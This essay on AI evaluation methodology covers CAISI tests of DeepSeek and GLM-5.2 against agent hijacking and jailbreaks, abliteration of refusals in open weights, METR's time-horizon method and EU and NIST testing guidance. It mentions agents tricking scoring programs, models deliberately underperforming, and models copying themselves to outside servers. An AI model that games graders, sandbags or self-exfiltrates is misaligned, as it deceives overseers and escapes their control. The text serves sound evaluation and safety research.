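The same problem is harder to avoid when one company sells access to a protected service and another publishes its model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained network. Anyone can download them and run the model without the developer's filters. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, has compared protected services with open-weight models several times. It has since become NIST's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

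In September 2025 CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Claude Opus 4. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports two large gaps:

- Agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as leading American models to fall for agent hijacking, CAISI's term for attacks that plant malicious instructions in emails, websites or other data an agent reads.
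- With a common jailbreak, the same DeepSeek model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

A buyer cannot tell how large the risk is from the "12 times" figure, since it would fit a rise from 1% to 12% as well as one from 5% to 60%. The second result includes both rates and is easier to use.

NIST's announcement does not describe the harness, how CAISI ran the models, or which safeguards were on. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that CAISI ran the weights locally instead of using the companies' interfaces. CAISI could do that with DeepSeek's models and OpenAI's gpt-oss, which have open weights, but not with GPT-5 or Opus 4. It must have used a hosted service for those two, where a provider's filters could have blocked some requests.

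TechRepublic gives compliance rates of 5 to 12% for the American models and 95 to 100% for DeepSeek's. If the American range includes gpt-oss, the open model that CAISI could run without a provider's filters, then that model's rate was also low, and hosting can't explain most of the gap.

CAISI gave a much fuller account of its methods in July 2026, when it tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. This is the set-up in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026):

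| | American closed models | Chinese open models |
|---|---|---|
| Where they ran | Companies' cloud services | CAISI's own servers |
| Harness for agent tasks | ReAct agent from the Inspect toolkit | The same |
| Safeguards in capability tests | Provider's filters off | None added |
| Safeguards in security and misuse tests | Provider's filters on | None added |

All the models kept the refusals they had learned in training, which CAISI calls model-level safeguards. CAISI used Z.ai's recommended settings and a compressed version of GLM-5.2 that Z.ai seems to offer customers. It reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check for errors.

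GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking well. CAISI tried 31 public attacks on a separate set of examples to find the most effective ones for each model and situation. None of the selected attacks hijacked GLM-5.2 in the test. In a second test, an automated system tailored attacks to each model. GLM-5.2 seemed to hold out longer than the other open models, which included DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6, but not as long as the protected American models. The second test covered only one malicious task and one route of attack.

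GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious questions about hacking, even with a jailbreak. But it never refused any of ten tasks that involved developing working software exploits, and it answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did.

CAISI's table of capability scores and its charts of refusals therefore cover different versions of the American models. With its filters off, GPT-5.5 scored 40.7 on the exploit benchmark, compared with 21.4 for GLM-5.2. But the public uses GPT-5.5 with its filters on, and might get less help with an exploit from it than from the weaker GLM-5.2. UK AISI and CAISI also switched off the American models' filters in their joint test of Kimi K3 (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* points out that the skills measured without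 filters are almost impossible to reach through public interfaces.

### Open weights against hosted services

CAISI added no filters to the Chinese models because a company running them itself would get them without filters. The comparison is fair for such a company, which is choosing between an unprotected model and a protected service. It may be unfair to Z.ai's own hosted service, which could have filters that the downloaded weights lack. CAISI acknowledges that tests through Z.ai's interface might give different results, especially on security.

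The set-up can also make open-weight models look safer than they are. GLM-5.2 refused 30 malicious questions, but anyone who has the weights can remove the model's learned refusals with further training or a technique called abliteration. CAISI did not test altered versions, and it describes its misuse results as a lower bound.

Public debate has mostly ignored these distinctions. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) quotes a supporter who took the 2025 results as confirmation that Chinese models are easier to subvert. GLM-5.2's record against public hijacking attacks shows that this isn't true of every Chinese model on every test. Wei (2026), in *How a Chinese model stopped a cyberattack when US guard rails failed*, argues that closed models are not inherently safer. That general point holds because a closed model's safety depends partly on filters that its provider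 can adjust or switch off, though one incident can't establish how often open or closed models fail.

Publishing separate rankings avoids some of these mix-ups. AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, lists bare models separately from systems with safeguards, so an open model doesn't rank below a rival just because the rival has a filter. But a company choosing between a bare model and a system with safeguards still has to compare across the lists, and it can see what the safeguards contribute only if the same model appears on both.

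### Which version to test

A buyer should test the product as sold, with its safeguards on, and record how often they interfere with the buyer's own work. Judging by Vals AI's overall scores, Fable 5's safeguards would rarely matter to a software company. A biology laboratory might find that Opus 4.8 answers most of its questions, in which case it should compare Opus 4.8 with the alternatives. Because providers keep adjusting their filters, the buyer should repeat the test after major updates.

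Developers who build on open weights must supply their own safeguards, so they first need the bare model's results in the harness they plan to use. They should then add their filters and rerun both the safety test and a test of ordinary work. They should compare only the filtered version with a hosted service. If the bare model does worse than a protected product but the filtered version matches it, the developer can still use the open model, as long as they run and maintain the filter.

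A regulator needs results with safeguards on, to see what ordinary users can do now, and with safeguards off, to see what could happen if an attacker got past the filters or the provider removed them. For open weights, the regulator should also test a version with the learned refusals removed, because the developer can't prevent others from making one. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) has warned that ordinary evaluations may miss differences in how Chinese models behave, which is another reason to test more than one configuration. If a regulator can run only one test of a closed model, it should leave safeguards on when judging a product already on sale and turn them off when deciding how strong the model's safeguards must be.

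## Tests for dangerous capabilities and the effort spent on each model

Tests for dangerous capabilities, such as carrying out a cyberattack without human help, are meant to measure what a model could do if someone equipped it well. Even when a regulator turns off the model's safeguards, the model still needs suitable tools, enough computation and a working harness. If testers leave one of these out, the model may fail at something that a better-equipped user could get it to do.

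A model that breaks into a practice server clearly has the skill, but if a model fails, it may lack the skill or the testers may not have found the set-up that brings it out. The score on a dangerous-capability test is therefore a lower bound on what the model can do. This matters most when a company has promised to add protections once a model reaches some threshold.

A low score can greatly understate what a model can do. Starace cites results from Pimpale and colleagues (2025) in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, scored 33% on SWE-bench Verified with low elicitation and 62.2% with high elicitation. The benchmark measures software repair rather than dangerous capabilities, but if a company had set a threshold at 50%, the model would have been well below it with low elicitation and well above it with high elicitation.

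A score can also be too high. An agent may trick the scoring program instead of doing the task, or it may have seen the answers in training. Testers have to rule out both before they can treat a score as a lower bound on the agent's ability.

### How METR measures time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities, is best known for a measure called the time horizon. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, define a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Task length is the time a skilled person needs, which is usually much longer than the model takes.

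The original suite had 170 tasks. One short task, choosing which of four files is a shell script, takes a person three seconds. A long one, speeding up a program that tests trading strategies, takes eight hours. METR paid professionals to attempt most of the longer tasks and averaged the times of those who succeeded. Each model then tried each task about eight times, and METR fitted a curve to the results:

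chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β × (log h − log t)))

Here t is the length of the task, h is the model's time horizon, and β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If a task is exactly as long as the horizon, the formula gives a 50% chance of success. A model with a horizon of two hours and a β of 0.86 should succeed at 80% of 24-minute tasks and 20% of ten-hour ones. Its 80% horizon is therefore five times shorter than its 50% horizon, and for real models the 80% horizon was four to six times shorter.

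METR uses these estimates when it judges risk, because a model with a long enough horizon might automate AI research, or copy itself to outside servers and keep itself running. In its report on OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR estimated a horizon of 162 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes, and called the model a low-risk improvement on its predecessors for both threats. In METR's published method, such ranges reflect random variation in the choice of tasks and in the runs, but not any improvement a better harness might have made.

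Time horizons have since grown a great deal. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models reach horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks, and that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. METR needed the new tasks because its previous suite had too few long ones, and it warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours on that suite were unreliable.

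People and models generally get the same instructions and affordances in these tests, but METR still had trouble getting its human testers to perform at their best. Kwa and colleagues calculated a time horizon for the testers in the same way as for models, and it came to about an hour and a half, compared with 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3. METR paid people for up to eight hours per task, but the pay scheme rewarded giving up early on a hard task and moving on to another, so Kwa and colleagues consider the human figure artificially low. A model's horizon can also be too low if its harness leads it to stop early.

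### Harnesses, token budgets and weeks of tuning

Kwa and colleagues used different harnesses for different models. They list ten models that ran in Modular, a simple loop in which the model issues one command at a time. OpenAI's o1-preview and o1 seemed to struggle with tools and feedback, so METR ran them in two other harnesses, Duet and Triframe. Before each step, Triframe has the model propose six commands and score each twice, then runs the highest-scoring one. This gives o1 several chances to avoid a bad command where a model in Modular gets one.

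GPT-2, from 2019, could not run in any of these harnesses because it can process so little text at once, so METR gave it zero on all the longer tasks without testing it. That assumption is safe here because a far stronger successor also scored zero, but it would not be safe for a model that might have succeeded with a different harness.

METR also tuned some models more than others. It spent two to three weeks of an engineer's time each on o1 and the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and made at most minor changes to the harness for the other models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's horizon was 18 minutes and GPT-4o's was 9, with both running in Modular. The published results can't show how much of Sonnet's lead came from the extra tuning, though Sonnet may well have been the stronger model. Kwa and colleagues describe their results as "a reasonable lower bound" and say that good elicitation can make a very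 large difference.

Token budgets are easier to check. METR plots each model's success rate against the number of tokens used and looks for the point where more tokens stop helping. Most of the models in the 2025 study levelled off far below their limits. A model that has levelled off at 8 million tokens gains nothing from a limit of 16 million, so two models with different limits can still be compared fairly if both have levelled off.

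However, if performance plateaus as the token budget grows, that shows only that the model can't use more tokens effectively in that harness. A different harness might use them better, for example by running several attempts and choosing the best. There was plenty of room to spend more on this, because more than 80% of the successful runs cost less than a tenth of METR's estimate for paying a person to do the same task.

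METR now tries to find a suitable harness for each model before the main test. It runs the model on a small development set of tasks, chooses among harnesses such as ReAct, Triframe, Claude Code and Codex, and fixes failures unrelated to the model's ability. It then runs the model six times on each task in a separate test set and checks for cheating and for budgets that were too small. The process takes at least one to two weeks per model, and METR has published no horizon for some well-known models because it lacks the capacity to test them all.

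### METR's harnesses against Claude Code and Codex

Anthropic and OpenAI have put far more work into their coding products than METR has put into ReAct and Triframe, so tests run in METR's harnesses might underestimate the two companies' models. METR (2026) checked this in February by running Claude Opus 4.5 in both ReAct and Claude Code, with 8 million tokens per task, and GPT-5 in both Triframe and Codex, with 16 million.

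To see whether the differences could be due to chance, METR used a bootstrap, repeating the calculation on many random samples redrawn from the results. Claude Code gave Opus a longer horizon than ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant, though the second favoured Triframe, METR's own harness.

METR also looked for technical faults by reading runs in which Claude Code and Codex had done much worse than its own harnesses. In some of these runs, the scoring program had rejected correct answers because of extra spaces or line breaks, so METR rescored them. This search could only help Claude Code and Codex, which makes their failure to outperform METR's harnesses more convincing. METR also gave Opus 32 million tokens in Claude Code, and the model's horizon barely changed.

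The transcripts suggest that the products had no advantage because Anthropic and OpenAI built them for programmers who check in and correct the agent, and nobody does this in METR's tasks. GPT-5 in Codex often ended its work with a report to a user who wasn't there, offering to do more if asked. Opus in Claude Code sometimes followed its to-do list to the end, found that the solution was poor, and submitted it anyway.

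The experiment doesn't rule out that harnesses make a difference. METR's preliminary results suggest that Opus does better in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe, so using either harness for both models would probably have put one of them at a disadvantage. In Codex, METR tested ordinary GPT-5 instead of GPT-5-Codex, the version OpenAI trained for that product. METR doubted that the specialised version would more than double the time horizon, but even a doubling would be a large error for a single model, equal to 3.6 months of progress at the current pace.

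### What unequal effort does to a trend

The trend in METR's estimates matters as much as the estimate for any single model, because governments and companies use it to guess when more dangerous models will arrive. If testers miss the same share of every model's ability, the trend is unaffected, but unequal effort can make progress look faster or slower than it is.

Suppose one model has a true horizon of 1 hour and another, released a year later, has a true horizon of 8 hours. That is three doublings in 12 months, or one every 4 months.

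| How much of each horizon the testers bring out | First model | Second model | Apparent doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of both | 1 hour | 8 hours | 4 months |
| Half of both | 30 minutes | 4 hours | 4 months |
| All of the first, half of the second | 1 hour | 4 hours | 6 months |
| Half of the first, all of the second | 30 minutes | 8 hours | 3 months |

An error in the doubling time shifts a forecast far more than an error that affects every model equally. Kwa and colleagues calculated this for o1, which had a horizon of 39 minutes. With a doubling time of 218 days, models would reach a horizon of one working month about 4.8 years after o1's release. If every horizon were half as long as measured, they would reach it only 0.6 years later than that. If the doubling time were twice as long, they would reach it another 4.8 years later.

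It is hard to say whether unequal effort has made METR's trend too steep or too shallow. Older models used tools poorly and may have needed more help than they got, which would make progress look too fast. New models often get only a week or two of testing, before anyone has had time to learn how best to use them, which would make progress look too slow.

A long trend is less sensitive to such errors than a short one. Between 2019 and 2025, horizons doubled about every 207 days, or between 10 and 11 times in total. Measuring only half of the last model's horizon would remove one of those doublings and change the apparent doubling time by about a tenth, compared with half in the one-year example above.

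Mistakes in the analysis can distort the trend in the same way. In March 2026, METR corrected an error in how it fitted its curves. The correction cut recent models' horizons by up to 20% but had less effect on earlier ones (METR, 2026). A 20% cut is about a third of a doubling, or a little over a month of progress at the current pace.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) re-estimates the trend, allowing for uncertainty in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Individual horizons were much less stable, and counting failed human attempts raised them by 28–47%. Errors in the human times affect all the models that try those tasks, so they mostly cancel out of the trend. The reanalysis doesn't test for differences in the effort spent on each model, which would not cancel out in this way.

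The effect of a better harness on a model's time horizon also depends on how long that horizon already is. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that tasks get steadily harder for AI as they take people longer. Tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. A model therefore needs much less improvement to go from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A small improvement to the harness could therefore make the horizon several times longer for a model in the 2-to-30-minute range, but only slightly longer for a stronger one. Equal effort on the two models would then distort the comparison even if both gained the same amount of ability from it.

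Unequal effort can reverse a ranking too. If model A has a true horizon of 10 hours and testers bring out 60% of it, they will report 6 hours. If model B has a true horizon of 8 hours and they bring out 90%, they will report 7.2 hours and rank B first. The evidence on how often this happens is mixed. Starace cites a study by Ndzomga (2026) of 33 harnesses and more than 70 model configurations, in which changing the harness made scores hard to predict but left the order of the models stable. In Starace's own experiment on GAIA, a different model came first in each of three harnesses. Even a stable order would be little help in a test for dangerous capabilities, which is meant to establish whether a model has passed a fixed level.

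### How far published results lag behind the frontier

Pimpale and colleagues found the 29-point gap for one model on one benchmark, so we can't infer from it how large such gaps usually are. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) looked at the literature more broadly. They audited 4,766 papers that evaluate language models and, as Starace reports, found that the median paper was 10.85 points behind the frontier on the Epoch Capabilities Index at the time of its evaluation.

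A gap of 10.85 points is a little more than half the distance between Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at 130 on the index, and GPT-5, at 150. Its effect on a score depends on the test. With the slope of 0.1 from the earlier video example, the stronger model would score about 75% where the weaker one scores 50%.

Gringras and Salahshoor call this distance a "publication elicitation gap", but it differs from what Pimpale and colleagues measured. Pimpale and colleagues held the model fixed and changed the elicitation, while the audit compares what researchers tested with the best that was available. A paper can therefore have a large gap simply because it tested an older or cheaper model, which some researchers do for good reasons, such as studying small models. This means the audit can't show how much the tested models would have gained from better harnesses. It is still a good reason not to read a typical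 paper's "language models cannot do this" as a statement about the strongest models of its day.

### Three rules for how much effort to spend

Testers can put the same amount of work into every model, keep working on each model until it stops improving, or put in as much work as a realistic misuser would. In this invented example, engineers improve the harness for two models and record each model's score on a test of dangerous capabilities each week.

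| Weeks of work | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40% | 50% | 53% | 53% | 53% | 53% |
| Model B | 25% | 35% | 44% | 52% | 58% | 59% |

With two weeks for each model, A leads by 53% to 44%. If the engineers stop only when a week's work adds less than 2 points, they will spend three weeks on A and five on B, and B will lead by 59% to 53%. If they spend three weeks on each because they expect a misuser to do the same, the models will be almost tied. If the developer's policy calls for stronger protections at 55%, only B will trigger them, and only if the engineers continue until the weekly gain falls below 2 points.

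Equal effort takes the least time of the three rules, four weeks in total, and is the easiest to verify. It suits a ranking because no company can complain that a rival got more time. But two weeks of work helps some models more than others, because engineers will get further with a model that resembles ones they already know or whose developer has published good instructions. The rule is also a weak basis for declaring a model safe, since the two weeks may end while the model's score is still rising, as happens with B.

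Working until the gains stop gives the best lower bound, but nobody knows in advance how long that will take. In the example it takes eight weeks. A plateau may mean only that the engineers have run out of ideas. A's score stays at 53% for three weeks, but a new tool in the sixth week could still raise it. Each extra week also raises the risk of fitting the harness to the test, so the engineers need a separate set of tasks for tuning, like the one METR has. Testers who want to finish, or whose employer wants to release the model, may decide too soon that the gains have stopped.

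Matching the effort spent on a model to what a realistic misuser could manage ties the result to an actual threat. A test of whether an amateur could use a chatbot to make a poison shouldn't depend on a harness that takes a team of specialists months to build. The effort can range from a few days of prompting for an amateur to months of further training for a state. But evaluators have to guess the misuser's skill, money and patience, and a conveniently low guess can keep a model below the threshold. The guess also goes out of date as people share better harnesses. This is a particular problem for open-weight models, because a developer can't withdraw them once misusers have those harnesses. Some threats, such as a model copying itself to outside servers, may not involve a misuser to match.

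Working until the gains stop is the best of the three options for deciding whether a model is safe to release, because missing a danger is the most serious mistake. Testers with less time can leave a safety margin instead. If more work could plausibly double a model's horizon, a developer with a threshold of 40 hours should act at a measured horizon of 20 hours. A publisher of rankings could reasonably choose equal effort, provided it states the amount.

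### The EU's code of practice and NIST's guidance

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) combines the second and third of these rules. Its safety and security chapter is for companies whose models could pose what EU law calls systemic risks, such as helping people make biological weapons. Companies that sign it agree to use elicitation that is at least "state-of-the-art" and to reduce the risk that a model deliberately underperforms. The elicitation methods it lists include prompting, further training, and adapting the harness, tools and computation available during the test.

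The code requires, at a minimum, that elicitation match what realistic misusers could manage and that the test match how people are expected to use the model, including equivalent harnesses and tools. A company that plans to sell its model inside a coding agent therefore can't rely on a test of the model without tools, even if the model looks safer in that test.

Signing the code is voluntary, but the EU's AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them using protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. A company can follow the code to show that it meets this requirement, and one that doesn't sign has to show it by other means.

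Two evaluators could follow the code carefully and still get very different scores. One might assume that the realistic misuser is a lone criminal with a subscription and a week to spare, and the other that it is a funded team that can retrain the model. Both choices are defensible, and the code doesn't prescribe a harness or token budget that would make their results comparable. "State of the art" also changes, so the same evaluator could get a higher score from an unchanged model a year later. This variation is tolerable in a rule meant to stop companies from underestimating their own models, but it means that a regulator can't rank two companies' models by the scores in their reports.

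NIST's AI 800-2, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*, applies to ordinary benchmark tests as well as tests for dangerous capabilities. CAISI, then the NIST centre that tested the Chinese models, issued it as a draft in January 2026. It covers choosing a goal and a benchmark, running the test, and analysing and reporting the results. Under this voluntary guidance, evaluators should choose test settings that fit the goal and report them along with the scores.

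Evaluators who follow AI 800-2 can also get different scores, because sensible goals can require different harnesses and budgets. But a reader of both reports should be able to see why the scores differ. If one evaluator used 8 million tokens and a simple loop, and another used 32 million and three weeks of tuning, the reader will know not to treat the gap as a difference between models. To get directly comparable scores, evaluators would have to agree beforehand on the tasks, tools, token budget and rule for when to stop tuning.
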